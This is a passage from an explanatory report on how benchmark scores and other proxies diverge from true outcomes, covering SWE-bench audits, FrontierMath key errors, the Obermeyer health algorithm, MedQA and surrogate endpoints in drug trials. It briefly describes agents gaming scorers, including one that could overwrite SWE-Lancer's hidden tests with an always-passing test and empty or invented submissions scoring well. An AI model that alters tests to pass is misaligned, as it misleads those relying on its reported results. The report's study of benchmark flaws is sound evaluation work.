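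The gap in points could also grow without passing patches getting worse. If maintainers always approved the same share of passing patches, the gap would widen whenever more patches passed. The figures for all models imply that automated scores rose by about 28 points a year and unadjusted approval by about 13. Approval therefore rose about 45% as fast as automated scores, which is no lower than the 39% of passing patches that maintainers approved on average.

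METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models on the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last in the maintainers' reviews, at 2 minutes. These estimates are unstable because SWE-bench has few very short or very long tasks, but they show that the models' ranking can change as well as their time horizons.

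The study covers one benchmark and one program for running the agents, and its newest model dates from September 2025. The agents had one attempt at each problem and received no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The gap alone also doesn't show whether the agents save developers time.

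### Adding stricter tests

Running extra tests takes less work than having maintainers review patches, and researchers can do it for thousands of patches. *SWE-ABS* ran extra tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. All of these patches had passed the original tests.

The researchers first had an AI model write new tests from the problem report, the reference patch and the original tests. The model then loosened any test that seemed to require a detail of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program identified the lines of code that the patch could affect, and the model added tests for any that the existing tests didn't run. Next, a model wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the original tests, and three AI models voted on whether each patch behaved differently from the reference. When a faulty patch passed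 the new tests, a model wrote another test to catch it, and when a harmless variation failed, a model relaxed the test responsible.

One of the resulting tests concerns Django, a framework for building websites. The report was a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, because the other program accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so 25 patches without the conversion also passed. They failed a new test with a numeric password. The report, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, does not mention numeric passwords, so calling these patches wrong relies on a judgement about what Django should accept.

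The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 problems. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The second-placed agent took the lead, although its score also fell, from 77.4% to 65.4%.

Stricter tests can also be wrong. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 problems and found 53 problems whose tests were tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests before counting 2,184 rejected patches. Leaving out the 53 problems reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. These problems make up 11% of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections, so the headline figure depends heavily on how well the researchers repaired their tests.

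*SWE-ABS* reports a false-negative rate of 10.6% (53 out of 500). However, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* explains that this is the share of problems that received a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. The share of correct patches rejected remains unknown. *SWE-ABS* also reports a manual review of 100 rejected patches, which attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but its published categories don't include correct patches rejected by mistake.

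UTBoost, an earlier set of extra tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Estimates of the share of false passes among these patches therefore range from 1% to 20%, depending on how thoroughly the researchers checked them and what they counted as an error.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often new tests accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. Twelve AI agent set-ups wrote tests for 619 problems, and the researchers ran these tests on 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches. The tests that caught the most incorrect patches, 88.6% on average, accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. If a study used them as its reference measure, a system that wrote only correct patches would score about 50%. Another set-up's tests caught 74.1% of the incorrect patches and accepted 76.5% of the correct ones. The best of the leading set-ups classified every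 patch correctly on only 9.2% of the problems.

The labels "correct" and "incorrect" in this study come from the benchmarks' official tests, after the researchers removed problems whose tests seemed weak or tied to one implementation. Some of the disagreements may still come from errors in the official tests. In one case, only the official tests checked the order of a server's addresses and only the new tests required an error message for an empty setting, though the problem report specified neither.

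### Confirming a false pass with a counterexample

A counterexample can settle some of these disputes by showing that a patch fails on a particular input. Zhang and colleagues used counterexamples to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench.

A script checked a passing patch only after two AI models from different companies had both labelled it incorrect. The script ran the same input on the original code, the code with the reference patch and the code with the patch under review. The patch counted as a false pass only if the first two versions gave the same output and the third gave a different one. Matching output from the first two means the developers' fix didn't change that behaviour, so a patch that does change it has probably broken something.

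CodeStory's SymPy patch meets this condition because it accepted a point with an imaginary coordinate, which both the original code and the developers' version rejected. A patch for pandas, a data analysis library, passed every original test but ignored an option called "into", and a script that used the option exposed the change.

The researchers applied the rule to 1,854 different passing patches written by a small model and confirmed 26.1% as false passes. For another 37.3%, at least one of the two AI models did not consider the patch correct, but there was too little evidence to confirm an error. The rule misses incomplete fixes because the original code and the reference patch are supposed to differ on the reported behaviour.

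It can also confirm too many false passes. When two of the researchers reviewed 15 confirmed false passes without knowing the verdicts, one judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12. A change in behaviour may be harmless if nobody has specified what the program should do in that case.

Requiring the original code to agree with the reference patch makes such ambiguity less likely. Wang and colleagues did not require this when they compared patches with the developers' fixes, and they could not decide on 51 of the 77 differing patches they inspected, according to the counts in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*.

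### Tests that reject correct patches

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems.

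In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to make type hints appear in diagrams. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which isn't mentioned in the problem description. A patch that displays the hints correctly but uses a different function name fails before the tests check its output.

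In 18.8% of cases, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one SymPy change fixed three faults in a function that finds modular roots, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

Some models passed unfair tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled it from Django's release history in its written reasoning. In such cases, the patch may well be correct, but passing is poor evidence of programming skill.

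OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, which it later audited. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks as potentially faulty. After AI agents inspected each of these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The other 445 tasks did not receive this closer review, so the audit could have missed faults among them.

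Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of those. Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their weak tests accept incomplete work. The engineers named this fault more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents found it in 4.1%. Fixing all the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

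### Why METR found few false fails and OpenAI found many

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. As a check, maintainers reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem (3.7%) where they would accept a patch that had failed. Correcting for this rate hardly changed the results. The 3.7% and OpenAI's 59.4% come from different samples and measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

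OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a capable model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for repeated failure. In the main sample of the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues, 74% of the tasks that a model never solved in eight attempts had tests that rejected correct patches, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The researchers confirmed such a fault only if an AI model wrote an alternative patch that followed the report and the tests rejected it. When they added the missing requirement to some of the reports, the model solved those tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same.

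The 59.4% therefore can't be applied to all of SWE-bench Verified. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the audit did not establish how many of the 362 unaudited problems have similar faults.

OpenAI's reviewers also judged the problems, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches. A problem is faulty if its tests unfairly require a function name that it doesn't mention, but a patch that fails those tests may also be wrong for another reason, in which case it isn't a false fail.

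METR's standard for a false fail was also stricter, because a maintainer had to be willing to accept the patch. Maintainers approved only about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. If they were equally demanding about working patches that had failed, they would have rejected most of them for reasons other than whether they worked, and the 3.7% would understate how often the tests reject a working patch.

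The 31 patches were also not a random sample, since they came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one problem in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The result supports METR's assumption for its own comparison, where the target is acceptance by maintainers, but it is weak evidence that SWE-bench's tests are fair.

### Errors in an answer key

Mathematical benchmarks usually avoid disputes over implementation because each problem has one right answer, but they can still have false fails if the answer key is wrong. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

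Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before its release. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, then arranged second reviews of a random subsample and found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, far more than the earlier estimate. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%.

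The revised version, released on 12 June 2026, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The most difficult tier had errors in 19 of its 50 problems, a rate no higher than in the rest.

If 42% of the problems had wrong answers in the key, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored 58%. The real limit was probably different, because Epoch counted errors in general and did not specify how many changed the expected answer. A wrong key rarely produces a false pass, since a model would have to make the same mistake, so correcting the key should mostly raise scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a second-hand summary of Epoch's announcements, reports that all scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar.

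The original estimate came from experts reviewing a random sample. The flaw was in their review, which served as the reference measure, rather than in the sampling. Solving each problem again would have taken hours, so the second reviewers may have checked the written solutions instead. Epoch has not published enough detail to tell.

### Scores for doing nothing

Reviewers and extra tests both make mistakes, but some outputs don't need review. If every task requires an agent to do something, an agent that does nothing has a true score of zero, so its entire proxy score consists of false passes.

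*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates conversations between customers and an AI agent that can look up and change records. A program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. When a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, the correct final state is the same as the initial one.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent using GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

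Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a valid benchmark. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. They treat the airline result as a failure of task validity, because leaving the database unchanged is the right outcome for a forbidden request, but an agent can do that without knowing the rules. The empty agent's true score is therefore zero only if the target includes recognising that the request is forbidden. The program checks only the database, so an agent can pass without replying to the customer, even though that would be poor service.

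The baseline shows how many tasks an agent can pass without any ability, but not how many passes a particular agent obtained that way, so subtracting 38 points from every other agent's score would be wrong. An agent that looks up the ticket, finds that the rules forbid a change and explains this to the customer deserves its pass.

The true score is also known in some cases of cheating. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace the hidden tests in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, with a test that always passes. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could overwrite its contents without the password. It could therefore score 100% without solving any of the tasks.

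Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, with empty and invented answers. An agent has to download trade records page by page, remove duplicates and submit the rest. An empty set of records with a tidy log and well-formed summary scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. The scoring program compared the number of records with the number the agent had reported, but never compared the records with the true data.

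The researchers also replaced the AI model with a simple script, which scored 96.8 out of 100. Two leading models both scored 97.5. The surrounding software already handled retries, duplicates and submission, so there was little left for a model to do. Changing only the scoring program or only the surrounding software did not produce a useful ranking. When the researchers changed both, so that the models had to handle these tasks themselves and the scoring program compared their records with the true data, the average scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

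An empty submission to *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing biological images, scores zero on every task, and the researchers also submit the correct answers to confirm that a perfect score is possible. These checks are easy to run and detect serious faults, but they cover only those two cases. SWE-bench problems already pass equivalent checks, because the original code fails the tests and the reference patch passes. The incorrect patches that still pass fix only part of a problem or break something else, and finding them requires stricter tests or expert review.

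## Benchmark scores compared with results in use

Reviewers and stricter tests examine the same outputs that a benchmark scored. People who deploy an AI system usually want to know about its results in use, such as whether patients get the right care or whether more working software reaches its users. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a separately measured outcome. A university admissions test has predictive validity if applicants with higher scores go on to get better degrees.

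A benchmark score can be a poor predictor of results in use because the metric is faulty, or because the tasks, users or technology changed between the benchmark test and the outcome. A better metric would help only if the metric is at fault.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to calculate a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked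 doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care. The researchers' main reference measure was the number of active chronic conditions each patient had in the year the score covered. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

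The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 a year and White patients' care cost $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less on average than White patients', which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and unequal treatment. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately for both groups will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. The scores and outcomes came from the same patients in the same hospital, so a change of setting cannot explain the difference.

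Cost and illness are highly correlated across all patients, and a check that ignored race could easily have missed the problem.

### Changing what the algorithm predicts

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the outcome an algorithm learns to predict. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

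| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the chosen group, which accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending.

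The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

In the study's larger and best-known estimate, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used the patients' recorded illnesses, which a real algorithm would have to predict, so the retrained algorithms are a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

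Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for need. The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most and assumed these were the sickest, but the study did not test this assumption.

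### Exam questions and hospital records

For AI models that answer medical questions, the usual proxy is an exam. MedQA, the benchmark that medical AI studies use most often, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether MedQA scores predict accuracy on real cases from a large academic medical centre.

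The researchers used questions whose correct answer is a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found ten notes in which a doctor had recorded the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan section. The models then had to reach the doctor's decision for those patients without answer choices.

The table gives the results as percentages. The last column is not in the paper but follows from the others, assuming they all cover the same questions. Biomerge, for example, answered 57% of the MedQA questions correctly. Of the hospital cases matching those it answered correctly, it got 49% right. To average 36% on all hospital cases, it must have got about 19% of the rest right, since 0.57 × 49 + 0.43 × 19 ≈ 36.

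| Model | MedQA | All hospital cases | Cases matching a question it got right | Cases matching a question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between MedQA scores and accuracy on hospital cases as modest, but the figures in the table give a correlation close to zero (−0.06). The model with the higher MedQA score was more accurate on hospital cases in 9 of the 21 possible pairs and less accurate in 11, with one tie. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which makes its 28% accuracy hard to interpret, but excluding GPT-4 raises the correlation only to 0.18. With only seven models, the 95% interval for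 the correlation runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, which is too wide to establish whether MedQA scores predict accuracy on hospital cases.

MedQA was more informative about which cases a given model would get right. For four of the seven models, the last two columns of the table differ by at least 27 points. A hospital that had already chosen one of those four could learn something from MedQA about which conditions the model handles badly, even though the scores were no help in choosing among the seven. The researchers conclude that a correct answer on MedQA does not strongly predict success on similar real cases, because accuracy on those cases was only slightly higher than on all cases, but the figure for all cases includes the similar ones.

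Much of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the change of setting. Doctors do not get a list of possible answers, and the models' accuracy on MedQA fell when the researchers added more choices. Hospital notes also mention far more medical concepts than exam questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. MedQA may therefore be a reasonable measure of whether a model can pick the right answer from a tidy summary, which is a different task from working through a patient's notes.

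The reference measure has limits too. It counts a model as right whenever it agrees with the doctor's note, even if the doctor was wrong, and it doesn't include what happened to the patient.

Alaa and colleagues recommend that hospitals run public benchmarks alongside their own records and publish only the resulting validity scores. Researchers could then learn which benchmarks predict clinical accuracy, and no hospital would have to share patient data.

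### Writing code and releasing software

In software, a measure can diverge from the final outcome even when it counts what it is meant to count. Researchers often measure coding activity by the number of commits, which are sets of code changes that a developer saves together. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared commits with later stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code.

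They studied tools that complete code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and followed both for 30 weeks.

With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions meant for users.

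The 180% is an average of each developer's percentage change, so it doesn't mean the total number of commits nearly tripled. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but the total rises by 11%. The least active developers had the largest percentage gains. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter and by 62% in the most active quarter.

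The figures for commits and releases also come from partly different groups of developers. The release analysis includes only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting a tool. For Claude Code, one of the agents, that was 2,800 of the 17,346 developers in the commit analysis. If these 2,800 were more active than average, the difference in samples may explain some of the gap between 180% and 30%.

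Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by a bottleneck. AI speeds up the writing of code, but people still have to review it and prepare it for release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, C, with human effort, H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two have equal weight, the output of a stage is

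output = [0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³]^(−1/3)

With equal weights, chosen for illustration, output is 1 when code (C) and human effort (H) are both 1. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises only to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. The researchers chose the elasticity to fit the pattern they had found, so the fit doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, developers might use AI to write more experimental code that they never intend to release.

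Developers may also adopt tools when they are about to become busier, which would inflate all of these estimates. To check, the researchers applied the same method to two products that do not use AI. Commits rose by 14% after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro and by 23% after they began using Docker, a tool for packaging software. A bias of this size would explain little of a 180% rise, but if it also affected releases, it could account for much of their 30% rise.

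More app releases don't necessarily mean more use. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores but has changed little on SourceForge, another software distribution site. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data fit either explanation. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

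Commits are still a fair measure of coding activity, but their relation to finished software seems to have changed with the tools. Automatic completion alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. When agents were added, the rise in commits was five times as large, but the rise in releases was only three times as large. A manager who assumed the earlier ratio still held would overestimate the increase in releases.

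### Novices in a laboratory

A benchmark that tests a model alone does not measure how people perform with its help. AI models do well on tests of biological knowledge, which has raised the concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether that knowledge helps in practice. People with minimal laboratory experience worked independently, with or without help from AI models, on five tasks that model how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the task sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

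This doesn't show that AI help made people worse, or that it had no effect. Four successes among 77 participants and five among 76 would produce these percentages. With counts that small, the 95% interval for the effect of AI help would run from about a 10-percentage-point drop in the completion rate to a 7-point rise, so AI help could have doubled the rate or cut it almost to zero.

Whether someone completes a whole procedure is also an insensitive measure. Suppose a procedure has four steps and a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. About 6.3% of novices would complete it. If AI help raised the chance to 55% at every step, 9.2% would complete it. A trial would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Success rates on individual tasks provide more information, though they are further from the outcome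 people worry about.

A model could answer 90% of biology questions correctly and still not help any novices finish a task if they didn't know what to ask, couldn't tell good advice from bad, or lacked the manual skill to follow it. Its score would then measure its knowledge accurately but poorly predict how useful it is to novices.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give the model alone the problems that participants faced and compare its answers with what participants did. If the model's answers were wrong, the benchmark would have overstated its knowledge of laboratory work, and if they were right, the difficulty would lie in how people used them. The trial's result applies only to models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much newer ones would help.

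### How often designers check their benchmarks

Comparisons of benchmark scores with results in use are fairly rare. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

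Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented some evidence of construct validity. The standard was generous, since it counted even a suggestion by the designers that their tasks captured what users want. The percentage is also approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed moderately (average kappa 0.52).

A benchmark without such evidence may still predict results well, but its users have no way of knowing whether it does. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model would handle larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

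Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to estimate the abilities behind benchmark scores statistically. Psychologists do this with factor analysis, which identifies a few hidden abilities that would explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. But larger language models do better on almost everything, so the main "ability" found this way may be little more than the model's size. Another approach predicts scores from a model's size, but it treats every score as exact, although benchmarks contain errors.

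Kearns combines the two. In his model, size affects a set of abilities, and the abilities affect the scores, with some measurement error in each. He fitted it to results from a public leaderboard. It explained the scores better than ordinary factor analysis did, and it predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the size-based approach.

This tests prediction, but the outcomes were scores on other benchmarks. If all the benchmarks leave out the same thing, such as the user, the model could predict every score correctly and still fail to predict results in use.

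### Whether rankings hold when levels do not

One defence of benchmarks is that they can rank models correctly even when the scores are misleading, as in the ImageNet replication. ImageNet's history also supports this defence. In 2012, a neural network beat other methods on the benchmark by a wide margin and set off the growth of deep learning. Researchers could see that it was the better method without knowing how accurate it would be in any real product. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he has studied both where benchmarks went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway.

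The defence depends on models losing similar amounts when they move from the benchmark to real work. On the new ImageNet images, their losses differed by about 3 points. Between MedQA and the hospital cases, Llama 3 lost 6 points and GPT-4 lost 43. That 37-point difference is larger than the 26-point gap between the highest and lowest MedQA scores, so the models' ranking could easily change. The ranking also changed when METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had passed automated tests.

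These cases suggest that a benchmark's ranking of models is most likely to hold on a fresh sample of the same task, as with ImageNet. It is less reliable when real work requires something the benchmark doesn't test, such as finding the relevant facts in a long medical note, because models with similar scores can differ in that ability.

Testing the defence directly takes many models. If benchmark scores and results in use had a true correlation of 0.5, researchers would need both measurements for about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few organisations try that many models on the same work. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test whether a laboratory measurement can stand in for survival, and they pool evidence from many trials to deal with it.

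## Substitute measures in medicine and online experiments

A trial that measures survival can take years, so medical researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size. They call this proxy a surrogate endpoint and the target the true endpoint. Researchers use the surrogate to predict whether a treatment that changes it will also change the true endpoint, but a correlation between the two across patients can't establish that these predictions are reliable.

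### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die of heart problems, so drugs that suppress the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by comparing two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the researchers already knew that the proxy would respond.

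They stopped this part of the trial early. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased deaths from the problem they appeared to treat.

A correlation across patients can mislead in several ways. A badly damaged heart may cause both extra beats and death, in which case suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. A drug may also affect survival by a route that bypasses the proxy. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on cancer trials, adds that doctors may change a patient's treatment in response to the proxy, as when a doctor sees a good scan and stops another drug that was helping. CAST showed that the drugs were harmful but did not establish how.

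### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate should let researchers test whether a treatment affects the true endpoint by testing whether it affects the surrogate. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions for this. The treatment must affect the true endpoint, it must affect the surrogate, and the true endpoint must depend on the surrogate. The fourth condition, usually called Prentice's criterion, is that the surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint, this means

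P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This condition means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. For it to hold in CAST, patients with the same number of extra beats would have had to be equally likely to die on the drugs and on placebo.

Verifying this means showing that there is no difference, which takes a lot of data. Suppose 100 patients in each arm have the same surrogate value and about 80% of them survive. The 95% margin of error on the difference in survival is about 11 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a 5-point drop in survival. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take almost 500 patients per arm at that surrogate value alone.

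Even in a large trial, treated and untreated patients who end up with the same surrogate value are no longer randomised groups. A patient with few extra heartbeats on placebo may have started with a healthier heart than one who needed a drug to reach the same count. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criterion ignores such common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so meeting it does not prove that the treatment works through the surrogate.

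Researchers also can't check all four conditions until a trial has measured the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, and by then they no longer need the surrogate for that treatment. A surrogate that passes for one treatment can fail for another. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

### The surrogate paradox

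In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Here is an invented trial with 100 patients in each arm, where the surrogate is a normal heart rhythm.

| Arm | Normal rhythm | Survivors among them | Abnormal rhythm | Survivors among them | All survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
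| Placebo | 50 | 45 (90%) | 50 | 35 (70%) | 80 |
| Drug | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 10 (50%) | 70 |

The drug raises the share of patients with a normal rhythm from 50% to 80%. In both arms, patients with a normal rhythm are more likely to survive than those without one. But the drug lowers survival from 80% to 70%, because it harms patients whatever their rhythm. Prentice's criterion fails because patients with a normal rhythm are less likely to survive on the drug than without it.

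*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated. Suppose each patient's outcome score equals the surrogate score on placebo and is 3 points below it on the drug. The surrogate then predicts the outcome exactly within each arm, but if the drug raises the surrogate by 1 point, it lowers the outcome by 2.

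*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- Within each arm, patients with higher surrogate values do at least as well on the true endpoint.
- For every surrogate value, the treatment leaves at least as many patients above it as the control does.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

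The drug in the table violates the last condition. The second condition is stricter than requiring the average surrogate value to rise. Suppose everyone on placebo has a surrogate value of 5, and 90% survive. On the drug, 60% of patients reach 10, and 95% of them survive. The other 40% drop to 0, and 20% of them survive. The average surrogate value rises from 5 to 6, while survival falls from 90% to 65%. Prentice's criterion can hold exactly here because survival depends only on the surrogate.

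### Comparing effects across many trials

A stronger design uses many randomised trials and treats each one as a single data point. Each trial supplies the treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the target. Researchers then fit a line through the points:

effect on target = a + b × effect on proxy + residual

Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in target effects that the line explains:

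R² = 1 − variance of residuals / variance of target effects

If the target effects have a variance of 10 across trials and the residuals have a variance of 2, R² is 0.8. Randomisation keeps common causes of the proxy and the target, such as a damaged heart, from biasing each estimated effect. Any effect on the target that bypasses the proxy adds to the residuals unless it is similar in every trial or varies with the proxy effect.

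A proxy can predict which patients will do better without predicting which treatments will help more. Suppose three drugs, each tested in its own trial, shrink tumours by 10%, 20% and 30%, and change survival by +2, −1 and +2 percentage points. The best-fitting line through the three trials is flat and R² is zero, even if patients with smaller tumours live longer in every trial. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually hold up at the patient level but more rarely at the trial level. Its example is pathological complete response, meaning that doctors find no remaining cancer after treatment. In some settings, treatments that produced more complete responses did not bring matching improvements in survival, a pattern that gives a low trial-level R².

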